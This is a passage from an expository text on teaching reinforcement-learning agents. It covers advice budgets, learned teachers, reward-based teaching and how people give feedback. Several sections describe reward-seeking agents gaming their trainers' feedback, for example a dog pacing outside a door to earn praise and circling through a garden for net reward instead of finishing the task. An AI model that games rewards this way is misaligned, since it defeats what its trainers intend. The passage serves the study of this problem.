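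The earlier examples show why the two errors are so unequal. If a mentor happens to cross one safe square of the floor and leaves, a learner that believes it has a teacher concludes that there is no trap and stops looking. If a mentor flips a fair coin twice for its own reasons, both flips match half the time, and when they do, the learner concludes that the coin always lands that way. In the room, the learner could take the expert's use of the upper doorway as a sign that the lower one is blocked.

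An unaware learner with a real teacher makes the opposite mistake. After one safe square or two flips, it believes it knows very little, so it keeps exploring. This wastes some of the teacher's effort, but the learner can still find the right answer. It is therefore safer for a learner to treat demonstrations as ordinary behaviour unless it has good reason to trust its teacher's choices. As the tile experiment showed, the learner still benefits from well-chosen demonstrations even if it treats them this way.

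Teacher and learner can also disagree about what they are looking at. In the cooperative game studied in *Show or Tell?* (2020), this disagreement harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey fine distinctions.

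## Telling the learner what to do, a limited number of times

A teacher that can talk to the learner can tell it to use the lower doorway instead of walking there to demonstrate, and unlike Whitehead's critic, it can speak before the learner moves. But a teacher that gives an instruction at every step is doing the task for the learner. Research on *action advising* therefore limits how often the teacher may give advice and looks for the best moments to give it.

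*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) set up the problem in a form that later researchers built on. The teacher has already learned the task and has a fixed policy. It watches the learner and, up to n times, names the action it would take in the learner's current state. The number n is the *advice budget*. The learner takes that action and updates its Q-values as it would after any other step, so advice has the same effect as exploration that happens to pick a good action.

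The teacher and learner need only a common set of actions. They can perceive the world differently and learn by different methods, and neither has access to the other's internal workings. Torrey and Taylor hoped such teachers would one day help people learn computer games, and they capped the amount of advice mainly because people have limited patience. They also warned that too much advice could hold back a learner that differs a lot from its teacher.

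How much the learner gains from advice depends on its initial Q-values. If they are high, untried actions look attractive, and the learner follows the advice once and then tries everything else. Torrey and Taylor therefore set them low, as Price and Boutilier had done.

### Four ways to spend the budget

The simplest rule is *early advising*, in which the teacher gives advice in the first n states the learner visits. With a budget of eight pieces of advice, the teacher could guide the learner in the room all the way from S to G through the lower doorway. The first piece would be wasted, though, because the learner already moves up from S without help.

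Under *importance advising*, the teacher saves its advice for states where the choice of action matters. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and worst Q-values there, using its own table:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

The teacher gives advice only if the importance, I(s), reaches a threshold t. In Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while four ghosts chase them, and the game ends if a ghost catches the player. Suppose the learner reaches a junction with a ghost close by on the left. The teacher's Q-values are 600 points for going up, 560 for right and 150 for left, so the importance is 450. Later, the learner is in a corridor with no ghosts nearby, where the Q-values are 600 for going on and 580 for turning back, so the importance is 20. If t is 200, the teacher gives advice at the junction but not in the corridor.

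The learner might have gone up at the junction without advice. Under *mistake correcting*, the learner announces its next action, and the teacher advises it only if the state is important and the action differs from the teacher's own choice. This can still waste advice. If the learner announces that it will go right, the teacher corrects it to gain only 40 points, because the junction's importance depends on the worst action, not the announced one.

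Having the learner announce its moves in advance takes extra communication, and a human player would be unlikely to agree to it. In *predictive advising*, the teacher instead predicts the learner's mistakes, using a program it trains after each game on the moves the learner just made. Predicting them is hard because the learner keeps changing and sometimes moves at random.

### What the advice was worth

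In Pac-Man, Torrey and Taylor gave the teacher a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in a single well-played game. One kind of agent described the maze with 16 simple features and levelled off at about 2,600 points a game. Another used seven carefully designed features and reached about 3,800. An agent moving at random earned 250. The researchers regularly paused training to test the learners without advice, so the scores reflect only what the learners knew.

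When the teacher and learner used the same features, importance advising was slightly better than early advising, and mistake correcting was better than both. Early advising greatly helped the 16-feature learner but made no significant difference to the seven-feature one. Predictive advising also beat importance advising, and for the 16-feature learner it matched mistake correcting, although only 79% of its predictions were right.

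The effects were weaker in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The budget was 100 pieces of advice, again fewer than the steps in one good run. No single move wins or loses this task, and the teacher predicted the learner's actions correctly only about half the time. Correcting mistakes and saving advice for important states still tended to help a little, but predictive advising lost its advantage. In both tasks, Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best, so the results show how the rules perform when well tuned. This did not apply to early advising, which has no threshold.

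A weak teacher could help a stronger learner. The 16-feature teacher sped up the seven-feature learner by correcting its actual or predicted mistakes, and the learner then overtook it. This teacher did best when it used up its advice budget quickly, while it still knew more than the learner. When both agents used seven features, the best mistake-correcting teacher spread its advice over 100 games.

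Importance is a good guide in Pac-Man because some mistakes there are fatal. In the room, the learner can undo any step, so a mistake adds at most two steps to its path. The importance of a square d steps from G is 0.9^(d−1) − 0.9^(d+1), which is 0.19 next to G but 0.10 on the square above S, where the learner makes its mistake. With a threshold of 0.15, the teacher would give advice only within three steps of G and never mention the lower doorway.

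### Who has to pay attention

All four rules require the teacher to watch every step until the budget runs out. In *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), the learner instead asks for help when its own Q-values for a state are close together, which suggests it hasn't learned which action is best. In the teacher's table, the same narrow gap means the choice hardly matters. A new learner can't tell these two cases apart because its own table is still full of zeros.

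*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared rules of both kinds in Pac-Man and added a joint rule. Under the joint rule, the learner calls the teacher when its own table shows a wide gap. The teacher then checks for an important mistake to correct and, if there is one, keeps watching until the learner no longer needs advice. The learners had first practised alone for 100 games.

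| Who starts the exchange | Score after 200 games | States the teacher had to assess | Games until the budget ran out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, to correct important mistakes | 3,056 | 72,382 | 90 |
| Learner, in unfamiliar states | 2,688 or less | 6,359 | under 40 |
| Learner calls, teacher decides | about as high as with the teacher alone | 64,711 | 140 |

The joint rule saved only about 11% of the teacher's attention, and it needed the teacher for more games. The longer period would matter to an expert visiting a laboratory, but not to someone who sits in a self-driving car every day anyway. The saving grew to about 92,000 states when the learner had practised for 300 games, because by then it had a better idea of which states were important. A joint rule under which the learner called when it was uncertain did worse than calling at random. When called, the teacher usually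 found that little was at stake and gave no advice.

Amir and colleagues expected importance to be a poor guide in tasks where an agent can immediately reverse each action, such as mapping new territory. The room is one such task. They thought the learner's uncertainty or the unfamiliarity of the state would be a better guide in these tasks.

Advice was especially valuable to a learner with a gap in its experience. Some learners first practised in a maze without power pellets, the items that let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for extra points. When the pellets were restored, these learners didn't work out how to use them, because they had learned to give them little weight. This was a pessimistic mistake of the kind Walsh and colleagues described, and the learners improved quickly once they had a teacher.

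### The best player may be the wrong adviser

So far the teacher has always recommended the action it would take itself. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) pointed out in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this can be bad advice for a weaker learner. The teacher's Q-values are correct only if the agent keeps acting as well as the teacher would, but a learner that gets occasional advice returns to its own policy after each piece. For example, the teacher might send the learner past a ghost towards a bonus that only a skilled player would survive to collect.

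In one experiment, researchers trained six Pac-Man teachers that differed in how they valued future rewards, and had each play 500 games alone. Each teacher then advised beginners at every fourth step until it had given advice 1,000 times. The best player averaged 3,634 points and the worst 2,493. Yet the worst player's advice improved the scores of every kind of learner, and it helped almost as much as advice from the most effective teacher, which had averaged only 2,608 points. One of the other teachers made a learner significantly worse.

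Of the six teachers, the two most helpful were also the steadiest players. Fachantidis and colleagues measured steadiness by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. It was 0.28 for these two and between 0.33 and 0.48 for the other four. Steadiness probably helps because advice has to be good whatever the learner does next, but six teachers is a small sample. In a second experiment with 30 teachers of the same type, the learner's score had a correlation of −0.3 with unsteady play and 0.3 with the teacher's own average score. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but both were equally strong, so this is weak evidence for choosing a teacher by its steadiness instead of its score.

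### Teachers that learn when to speak

A threshold needs tuning for each learner. In Q-Teaching, which Fachantidis and colleagues introduced in the same article, the teacher uses reinforcement learning to find out when to speak. It observes the learner's state, the remaining budget, how many games the learner has played and whether the current state resulted from advice. In some versions it also knows what the learner intends to do. It can either recommend its own best action, a\*, or keep quiet. Keeping quiet earns it nothing, and advice earns it

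r = Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, â)

where the Q-values are the teacher's. In one version, â is the action the learner has announced, and in the other it is the worst action available. If the learner at the junction announces that it will go right, advising it to go up earns the teacher 40 in the first version and 450 in the second.

The table gives the learners' average scores over 1,000 games of training.

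| Teacher | Knows the learner's intention | 16-feature learner | 7-feature learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 1,485 | 3,080 |
| Early advising | no | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| Importance advising | no | 2,027 | 3,162 |
| Q-Teaching, worst action | no | 2,048 | 3,116 |
| Q-Teaching, announced action | yes | 2,062 | 3,222 |
| Q-Teaching, worst action | yes | 2,103 | 3,235 |
| Mistake correcting | yes | 2,086 | 3,430 |

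Almost any advice helped the 16-feature learner, but timing mattered more for the stronger learner. With the stronger learner, mistake correcting lasted for 240 games, while the Q-Teaching teachers used up their budgets within 13. Rewarding the teacher according to the learner's announced action worked no better, although it seems more sensible. Fachantidis and colleagues attributed this to the learner constantly changing, so that the same advice earns a different reward from one game to the next. Q-Teaching needs no threshold, but each teacher had to practise on 500 learners first. An earlier learned teacher by Zimmer and colleagues got similar results but had to watch 1,000 games per learner, compared with at most 42 for Q-Teaching.

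The reward in Q-Teaching depends on whether the advised action is better, and not on whether the learner learns anything from it. Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Teaching*, rewarded the teacher for the learner's progress. Until the learner reaches a set standard, the teacher earns

r = −1 + m(θ′) − m(θ)

where m is the learner's performance on the full task, and θ and θ′ are its parameters before and after it has trained under the teacher's latest choice. The −1 makes the teacher hurry, and the rest tells it whether the choice helped.

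This teacher chooses where the learner starts its next attempts, or which goal it practises, rather than recommending actions. In the room, it could start the learner beside the lower doorway. The teacher observes a sample of the states the learner has met, and the learner's Q-values or preferred actions in those states.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested their teachers on new learners in two mazes and on a simulated robot arm. These learners improved faster or ended up better than those that trained alone or from random starting points. In one maze, the area under the learning curve, a measure of the learner's overall progress, was 26.5 with the full reward and 20.3 when the teacher earned only the −1. For the robot arm, the figures were 34.6 and 16.5. The area for the same maze fell much further, to 2.1, when the teacher received the learner's raw parameters instead of a sample of its behaviour.

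### Two beginners who advise each other

All these teachers trained before they taught. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduces LeCTR, a method in which two agents learn a joint task from scratch, without an expert, and can ask each other for advice. An agent decides whether to ask based on its own situation and Q-values. Its partner sees both of these, plus the partner's own Q-values for the same situation. The partner can recommend any action, including one it would not take itself, or decline to answer.

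Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents learn the task from the beginning, using their current habits of asking and advising. In the second, they adjust those habits according to how much the advice helped. The researchers tried six ways of measuring this. Under the best one, which was also among the crudest, the asker and the adviser both earn 1 if the asker's estimate of its future reward has risen above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

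In two of the tasks, a hallway of 17 squares and a 17-by-5 grid, the two agents scored when they reached opposite goals. In the third, they had to coordinate their choices in a simple repeated game. The table gives the final value of the policies they learned.

| Method | Repeated game | Hallway | Grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Early advising by an expert | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
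| Importance advising by an expert | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| LeCTR | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The experts did badly because they always recommended the action they would have taken themselves, which gave the learner little chance to explore. They did even worse when the two agents numbered their actions differently, since a teacher's "up" might be the learner's "left". LeCTR's advisers learned to account for the different numbering. When each piece of advice carried a penalty, one agent did most of the advising.

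The comparison favors LeCTR because the table shows the best of its six reward schemes. Four of the other five did worse than no advice in both the hallway and the grid. The agents also had to learn the task several times before their advice was useful, but they could reuse what they had learned about advising. On a flipped version of the grid, advisers that were no longer learning raised the area under the learning curve from 24 to 68.

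### When the advice stops

Omidshafiei and colleagues also tried training advisers on the reward from the task itself. The advisers learned to recommend the best action every time, and adviser and learner scored well together. But the learners did badly when they had to choose for themselves. They had tried only the recommended actions, so they hadn't learned why those were better. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, a 2020 paper, showed that learners who ask for advice can also end up learning less if they have no rule for when to stop asking.

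Even well-timed advice may only speed up learning. Fachantidis and colleagues argued that a limited amount of advice can't raise the level a learner finally reaches. Suppose the teacher can tell dangerous ghosts from edible ones and the learner can't. The teacher says "flee" in one situation and "chase" in another, but the two situations look the same to the learner, so it can't keep up both habits on its own. The argument depends on the learner eventually reaching its own best level without help, though, and the learners that ignored the power pellets showed no sign of doing so.

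If the learner becomes better than its teacher, the advice can hold it back. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (2016) has the learner follow its teachers at first and then switch to a policy based on its own experience. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) phases out the teacher by having the learner multiply the probability of every action the teacher hasn't recommended by a number c, which rises in steps to 1. Suppose a learner has four equally likely actions and the teacher recommends one. With c at 0.2, rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives the recommended action a 62.5% chance. With c at 0.6 the chance falls to 36%, and with c at 1 the teacher has no influence.

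In *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castagna, 2025), several learners share records of their experience instead of relying on a permanent teacher. Each learner takes records from whichever peer currently seems the most useful source. In four simulated tasks, this method did at least as well as the established methods it was compared with, and the gains were larger in the more complex tasks.

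An instruction that stays in force can also do harm if it is slightly wrong. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learning got much worse when the researchers gave the learner a seemingly harmless rule in advance, to go up whenever it was on a ladder. In a different task, where the learner asked an expert only when it was uncertain, advice led to higher rewards and steadier learning. Storing advice is still attractive when the mentor can give only a little, because the learner can reuse it, as in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026).

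A learner with several teachers also has to decide which to trust. In one experiment in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), learners chose the teacher whose advice had earned the most reward in total, yet they came to prefer teachers with low rewards. This may be partly because a running total favours whichever teacher the learner has already consulted most.

### Language models as advisers

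A large language model has broad general knowledge, so it can often advise on a task without being trained for it first. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) gives this as a reason to use one as the teacher for a program that defends computer networks. But each answer takes time and money, so the number of queries must still be limited. The model's output is also text, which another step must turn into an action. One earlier method queried the model separately about every possible action, which soon becomes expensive.

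In *When to ASK* (2026), an agent that has finished training consults a small language model only when it is uncertain. It runs its network several times with random parts switched off, and asks for help if the results disagree. A follow-up, *ASK in the Dark* (2026), notes that language models struggle with long sequences of decisions, so constant advice would often be confident and wrong. The answers don't change the agent's policy, so the model helps it act but not learn. If the agent meets the same state again, it will be just as uncertain.

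*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask for advice. An agent in an unfamiliar corridor may be uncertain, yet keeping going may be the best action under every plausible estimate. Advice can be more useful at a familiar junction, where a small change in the agent's estimates could reverse its choice. The method therefore makes a cautious estimate of an answer's value before asking for it, then separately checks whether to act on the answer. This combines the learner's uncertainty, which Clouse used, with the importance of the decision, which Torrey and Taylor measured.

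Another approach is to wait until the learner fails. In *When and What to Teach* (2026), a program that carries out tasks on websites first tries each task alone. If it fails, the system decides whether to use one of a limited number of calls to a stronger language model, which then attempts the same task from the start. If the model succeeds, the learner can train on the contrast between the two attempts. A full attempt takes more computation than naming a single action, but the system never uses a call on a task the learner could already do.

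The adviser can also be the one that learns. *AdviSD* (2026) trains an adviser to assist a leading language model whose parameters stay fixed. Before each of the model's responses, the adviser reads the conversation so far and either writes some advice or stays silent. It earns a reward between 0 and 1 when the task ends, and training compares this reward with those from other attempts at the same task. This comparison gives every piece of advice in an attempt the same credit, so it can't show which pieces helped. To address this, the method also gives a copy of the adviser feedback on the finished attempt, and trains the adviser to give the advice that the copy would have given. The model learns nothing lasting from the advice, because each piece goes into a single temporary request and never enters the model's record of the conversation.

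## Steering the learner with rewards

A trainer can more easily reward a dog with treats than show it how to carry a ball in its mouth, and the dog can't follow detailed instructions. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2021) used dog training as an example in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, where they calculated how quickly the best possible teacher could teach with rewards and punishments.

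Like Whitehead's critic, this kind of teacher responds to an action only after the learner has taken it. But this teacher sets the size of each reward, and the learner uses the reward to update its Q-values directly.

Suppose the teacher in the room wants the learner to step up into G from the square below it. A demonstrator can walk to that square and step up. A teacher that can only give rewards can't reward that step until the learner reaches the square, and a learner that uses the upper doorway never reaches it. The teacher therefore has to use rewards to lead the learner there first, one square at a time.

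The teacher can begin on the square above the start, ruling out the wrong actions one at a time as the critic did. With a step size of 0.5, a reward of −0.8 lowers the learner's Q-value for going up from 0.35 to −0.05, which is below the untried actions' value of 0. Once "right" is the best action left, the teacher has to repeat the process on five more squares before it can teach the step into G.

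### Four levels of control

Zhang and colleagues assume a powerful teacher that sees the learner's Q-table, knows exactly how each reward will change it, and can make rewards as large as necessary. The teacher has a target policy, which need not be the best one for the learner, and it stops as soon as the learner prefers the target action in every state, even if the Q-values are still wrong.

Researchers compared four teachers that all set the learner's rewards but differ in what else they control. A Level 1 teacher dictates everything the learner experiences, including the learner's own action, so it can teach the right action for each state in one step. A Level 2 teacher can put the learner in any state but can't choose its action, so it may have to rule out the wrong actions one by one. At Level 3, the learner has to reach each state through its own actions, but when an action has several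 possible results, the teacher decides which one occurs. A Level 4 teacher controls only the rewards. If the floor is slippery and half of all steps fail, a Level 3 teacher can make every step succeed, while a Level 4 teacher has to leave it to chance.

The table gives the teaching dimension for each level, here the average number of steps the best teacher needs in the hardest case. S now stands for the number of states, A for the number of actions in each state, H for the number of steps in a trip, and D for the distance to the state that is hardest to reach. The learner takes an action other than its favourite with probability ε, and p is the probability of the least likely possible result. In the example, S is 100, A is 4, H is 20, D is 10, ε is 0.1 and p is 0.5.

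| Level | What the teacher controls | Teaching dimension | Steps in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Everything | S | 100 |
| 2 | Everything except the learner's action | S(A − 1) | 300 |
| 3 | Rewards, and which possible result occurs | about SAH · (1/(1 − ε))^D | about 23,000 |
| 4 | Rewards only | about SAH · (1/((1 − ε)p))^D | about 23 million |

The results for Levels 1 and 2 are exact, while the others leave out constant factors. At Level 2, a learner that explores may find the target action early, which saves visits, or retry an action the teacher has already ruled out, which wastes one. Zhang and colleagues showed that in the hardest case these effects cancel exactly, so a state takes A − 1 visits on average whatever ε is.

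### Why random exploration gets in the teacher's way

The number of steps rises from 300 to 23,000 because the learner now has to move through the environment to reach each state. To show that no teacher can avoid this, Zhang and colleagues designed an environment shaped like a peacock, with a chain of ten states as the neck, 89 states as the tail, and one state as a trap. In each neck state, one action leads forward and all the others lead to the trap, where the learner stays until the trip ends. In each tail state, the learner initially ranks the target action last. It therefore has to visit each tail state three times on average, and every visit takes a new trip along the neck.

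Even if the learner already prefers the right action all along the neck, it gets through only if it takes ten steps in a row without exploring. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so each visit takes 2.87 attempts on average. At 20 steps per attempt, that is 57 steps per visit, or about 15,300 steps for the whole tail. A Level 4 teacher also relies on luck for all ten steps to succeed. In a similar environment with a branching tail, the chance of a successful trip is 0.45¹⁰, or about one in 2,900.

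Zhang and colleagues also described NavTeach, which at Level 3 needs at most about 34,200 steps in any environment with these numbers. The teacher finds a shortest route from the start to every state. It uses rewards to lead the learner to a state at the end of a route, then teaches the target action there. It begins with the far ends of the routes and works back towards the start, so later routes never pass through a state it has finished teaching. On the way to a state, it may have to teach actions that contradict the target policy and replace them later. If the learner strays from the route, the teacher chooses rewards that leave the learner's Q-values unchanged.

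If the learner never explores, the Level 3 figure falls from 23,000 to 8,000. The difference grows quickly with distance. A learner with ε at 0.1 would cross a neck of 50 states only 0.5% of the time. The learner doesn't need random steps with this teacher, because the teacher can get it to try any action by lowering the values of the others.

The peacock is a worst case because a single random step ruins the whole trip. In the room, the learner could undo such a step and carry on. Every action there also has one fixed result, so a Level 3 teacher would have no more control than a Level 4 teacher.

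### Compared with learning alone

Some unaided learners can come within δ of the best possible total reward in a number of steps proportional to H³SA/δ². Zhang and colleagues point out that a teacher at Level 3 or 4 needs only about HSA steps if every state is reasonably easy to reach. This is an improvement by a factor of H², or 400 for trips of 20 steps. The teacher's advantage holds even with a simple greedy learner that might never find the best policy by itself.

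Demonstration is faster still, because the learner doesn't have to try every action to find out which is right. A demonstrator that can start from any state needs only S steps, the same as a Level 1 teacher. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learning alone takes the most steps, learning from rewards fewer, and learning from demonstrations the fewest.

This ranking doesn't hold for the Level 4 teacher in the example. Suppose each step earns at most 1, so a trip earns at most 20, and an unaided learner is allowed to fall short of the best total by 1. Leaving out constants, that learner needs 3.2 million steps, far fewer than the teacher's 23 million. The teacher needs more because it has to teach the right action in every state, including states the learner reaches once in 2,900 trips. The unaided learner can ignore those states because they hardly affect its average reward.

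### When the learner works for praise

A trainer who can't see the learner's Q-values may follow a simpler rule, such as rewarding every step in the right direction. Ho, Cushman and colleagues illustrate the danger in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* with a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a path into the house without trampling the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit whenever he moves along the path towards the house.

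Suppose the walk takes four steps, the last one through the door, and each biscuit is worth 1. With γ at 0.9, walking straight in earns Fido 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or 3.44. But he could also stop in front of the door, then step back and forward again forever. He would then get a biscuit on every other step, for a total of 6.16 including the first three biscuits. Fido will learn to pace outside if he treats biscuits as rewards to accumulate, but he will go in if he takes each one to mean "that was right".

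The owner could reward Fido only for entering the house, but then he would have to find his way there by chance. She could also punish him for stepping back, if the punishment outweighs the biscuits he can gain by it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to set such rewards and punishments, now called potential-based shaping. The trainer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state, and adds the following to the reward for a step from s to s′:

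F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A natural choice of potential for Fido is minus the number of steps left, which is −4 at the start of the path, −1 in front of the door and 0 inside. The four steps forward then earn rewards of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and stepping back from the door earns −0.8.

When these extra rewards are added up with discounting, the potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Fido goes in, only minus the potential of the starting point, which is 4, remains. If he never goes in, the potential of the latest state also remains, but discounting shrinks it towards zero.

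| What Fido does | Biscuit for every step forward | Potential-based shaping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walks into the house | 3.44 | 4.00 |
| Paces in front of the door for ever | 6.16 | 4.00 |

The extra rewards come to 4 whatever Fido does, so they can't change which behaviour is best for him. If he gets any reward for being in the house, he should go in. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, no other kind of change preserves the best behaviour in every environment, although others may work in particular ones.

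The extra rewards do affect how the learner explores early on. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that they lead to the same updates as starting the Q-values at the potentials and adding no rewards. The teacher is in effect choosing the learner's starting values, as Price and Boutilier did. This helps if the teacher wants the learner to find its own best policy sooner, but it can't teach a target policy that conflicts with the learner's rewards.

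### What people use rewards for

Ordinary trainers use rewards for several purposes at once, including some that a Q-learner cannot recognise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie was a Q-learner in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. The trainers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The researchers told the trainers that these messages were feedback and could not be used to tell Sophie what to do.

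Many trainers tried to tell Sophie what to do next anyway. Eight attached fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object she had used. Fifteen rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. They apparently meant "use this next", but the learning rule credited the reward to Sophie's last action. The program ignored which object a reward was attached to, and many trainers stopped attaching rewards to objects once they noticed that it made no difference.

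On average, 69.8% of the trainers' rewards were positive, and most trainers gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said they thought she would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people may also have given up on punishment because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

People gave feedback more often over the first three quarters of training, although the experimenters had expected them to give less as they got used to the task. In interviews, people said they gave more once they realised it was helping. This timing did not suit Sophie, the Q-learning agent they were training, because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards. Even so, all but one of the 18 participants taught Sophie the task.

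Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people intend rewards as incentives or as messages. In their task, a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, without stepping on the four garden squares at the bottom right. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 single moves by different dogs and responded to each move on a scale ranging from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

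Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one loop that gave the dog more reward for going in circles than for doing nothing. They should have avoided such loops if they meant their rewards as incentives. One loop went along the path, down through the garden and back to the start. Many people praised the dog for each step along the path, scolded it for its steps in the garden and praised it again for leaving. On average, a full lap gave the dog a total reward of 1.20, on a scale where praise is worth 0.5 and a treat 1.

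People didn't seem to think the scolding would put the dog off. Of the 39, 35 said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. The results were similar when the scale had only physical rewards and punishments or only spoken ones, so people weren't just using treats as payment and praise as a message.

About two-fifths of the trainers rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as people would if they were using feedback to communicate. A similar number praised the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. They may have been teaching it to stay on the path first and planning to teach it to reach the house later, but a dog that wanted praise could have earned it by walking back and forth.

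### Whether trainers notice the loop

Trainers who have watched a dog for a while may reward its intermediate steps less without stopping altogether. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight game days. They fixed the dog's moves in advance so that it seemed to improve, then performed perfectly for two days, and on the last day walked the loop through the garden. People had reduced their rewards by then, but 24 of the 37 still gave the dog more reward than punishment for the lap, and the average net reward was 0.67.

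Next, Ho, Cushman and colleagues had 180 people train dogs that learned from the feedback. Some dogs tried to collect as much reward as possible, and others used the feedback to infer what the trainer wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that inferred what the trainer wanted reliably learned to enter the house. The reward-seeking dogs kept collecting praise along the way. In simulations, trainers who rewarded only the final step and punished mistakes could teach every kind of dog, so the task wasn't too hard. The people training reward-seeking dogs didn't reduce their rewards for intermediate steps any more than the other trainers did.

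These dogs chose a random action 20% of the time, which made it harder for human trainers to see what they had learned. Ho's *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* reports a version without random actions, where trainers could more easily see when a dog was exploiting them. Some trainers noticed, and those who succeeded cut the rewards for intermediate steps until the loop no longer yielded a net reward. Of the dogs that treated feedback as rewards to collect, 59 out of 115 had at least one perfect day, compared with 57 out of 59 that treated it as messages. Random exploration had hindered even the all-knowing teacher of Zhang and colleagues by taking the learner off the teacher's route.

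Encouraging exploration with high starting values for untried actions also caused trouble in the same experiment. Only two of 30 Q-learners that started this way ever had a perfect day, compared with 26 of 30 that started at zero. High starting values had greatly helped Koenig and Simmons's unaided learners, but here they made the dog keep trying other actions before it settled on what its trainer had praised.

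Treating feedback as a message may work well between people. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message. A trainer used to human learners has little reason to worry that a learner will misbehave to earn more praise for stopping.

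### Seeing progress without seeing how the learner learns

People are good judges of how much a learner has learned. In the experiment with the dog whose moves were fixed, the trainers' ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with how often it was programmed to choose the right action.

Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, tested this with 34 people who only watched clips of two simulated robots, taken from early, middle and late in training. One robot had to clean a room without breaking any vases, and the other had to push a box of medicine across a table. The viewers' estimates of how much each robot had learned closely followed its actual progress.

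The viewers were less reliable about how the robots were learning. They often mentioned feedback or trial and error, but they also credited the robots with planning, reasoning and remembering where things were. The most common explanation for the robots' decisions, mentioned 90 times, was that they were acting on the outcome they expected. One viewer thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quarters and searched them in order, though it was an ordinary tabular Q-learner. A trainer who believed this might well expect the robot to work out what the trainer meant by a reward. But these viewers couldn't give rewards, so the study doesn't show whether such beliefs lead to worse teaching.

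### Leading a dog away from its door

If people misjudge how a learner works, one might show them its Q-values. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, on a task where the teacher has to lead the learner away from its goal. Their motivating example is a father teaching his daughter to forage for berries. If he takes her straight to a bush, she eats berries but doesn't learn how to find another bush.

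In the experiment, a virtual dog stood on the last of four tiles in a row, right next to its door. People had to teach it to go towards the door from every tile, but a dog that goes straight home never visits the other three. The best teacher, like NavTeach, therefore starts by punishing the dog for going home or rewarding it for moving away until it reaches the far end. The teacher then trains it to turn round, one tile at a time. This takes 11 steps on average, whatever the dog's step size and discount factor.

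Most of the 791 people recruited trained three dogs each, with at most 40 steps per dog. Everyone could see the dog's Q-values. Half of the groups could also see how a reward would change those values before they gave it. The table gives the percentage of dogs that learned to go home from every tile.

| How the dog learned | With preview | Without preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51 | 47 |
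| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47 | 47 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 37 | 35 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22 | 25 |
| Adding up the feedback for each action | 30 | 33 |
| Averaging the feedback for each action | 27 | 26 |

The preview made successful lessons slightly shorter but didn't significantly affect how many dogs succeeded. Successful lessons took about 21 steps or more on average, roughly twice as many as the best teacher needed. This comparison is a little unfair to the trainers, because Chuang and colleagues left out dogs that learned in fewer than 11 steps, since these had probably been lucky, but the best teacher's average includes its lucky lessons.

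Looking ahead made the dogs harder to train. A Q-learner with a discount factor (γ) of 0 judges an action only by the feedback for that action, so it has no reason to walk in circles for later praise. In that respect, it resembles the dogs in Ho and colleagues' work that treated feedback as messages. But two kinds of dog that added up or averaged their feedback also ignored future rewards, and they did much worse than the Q-learner.

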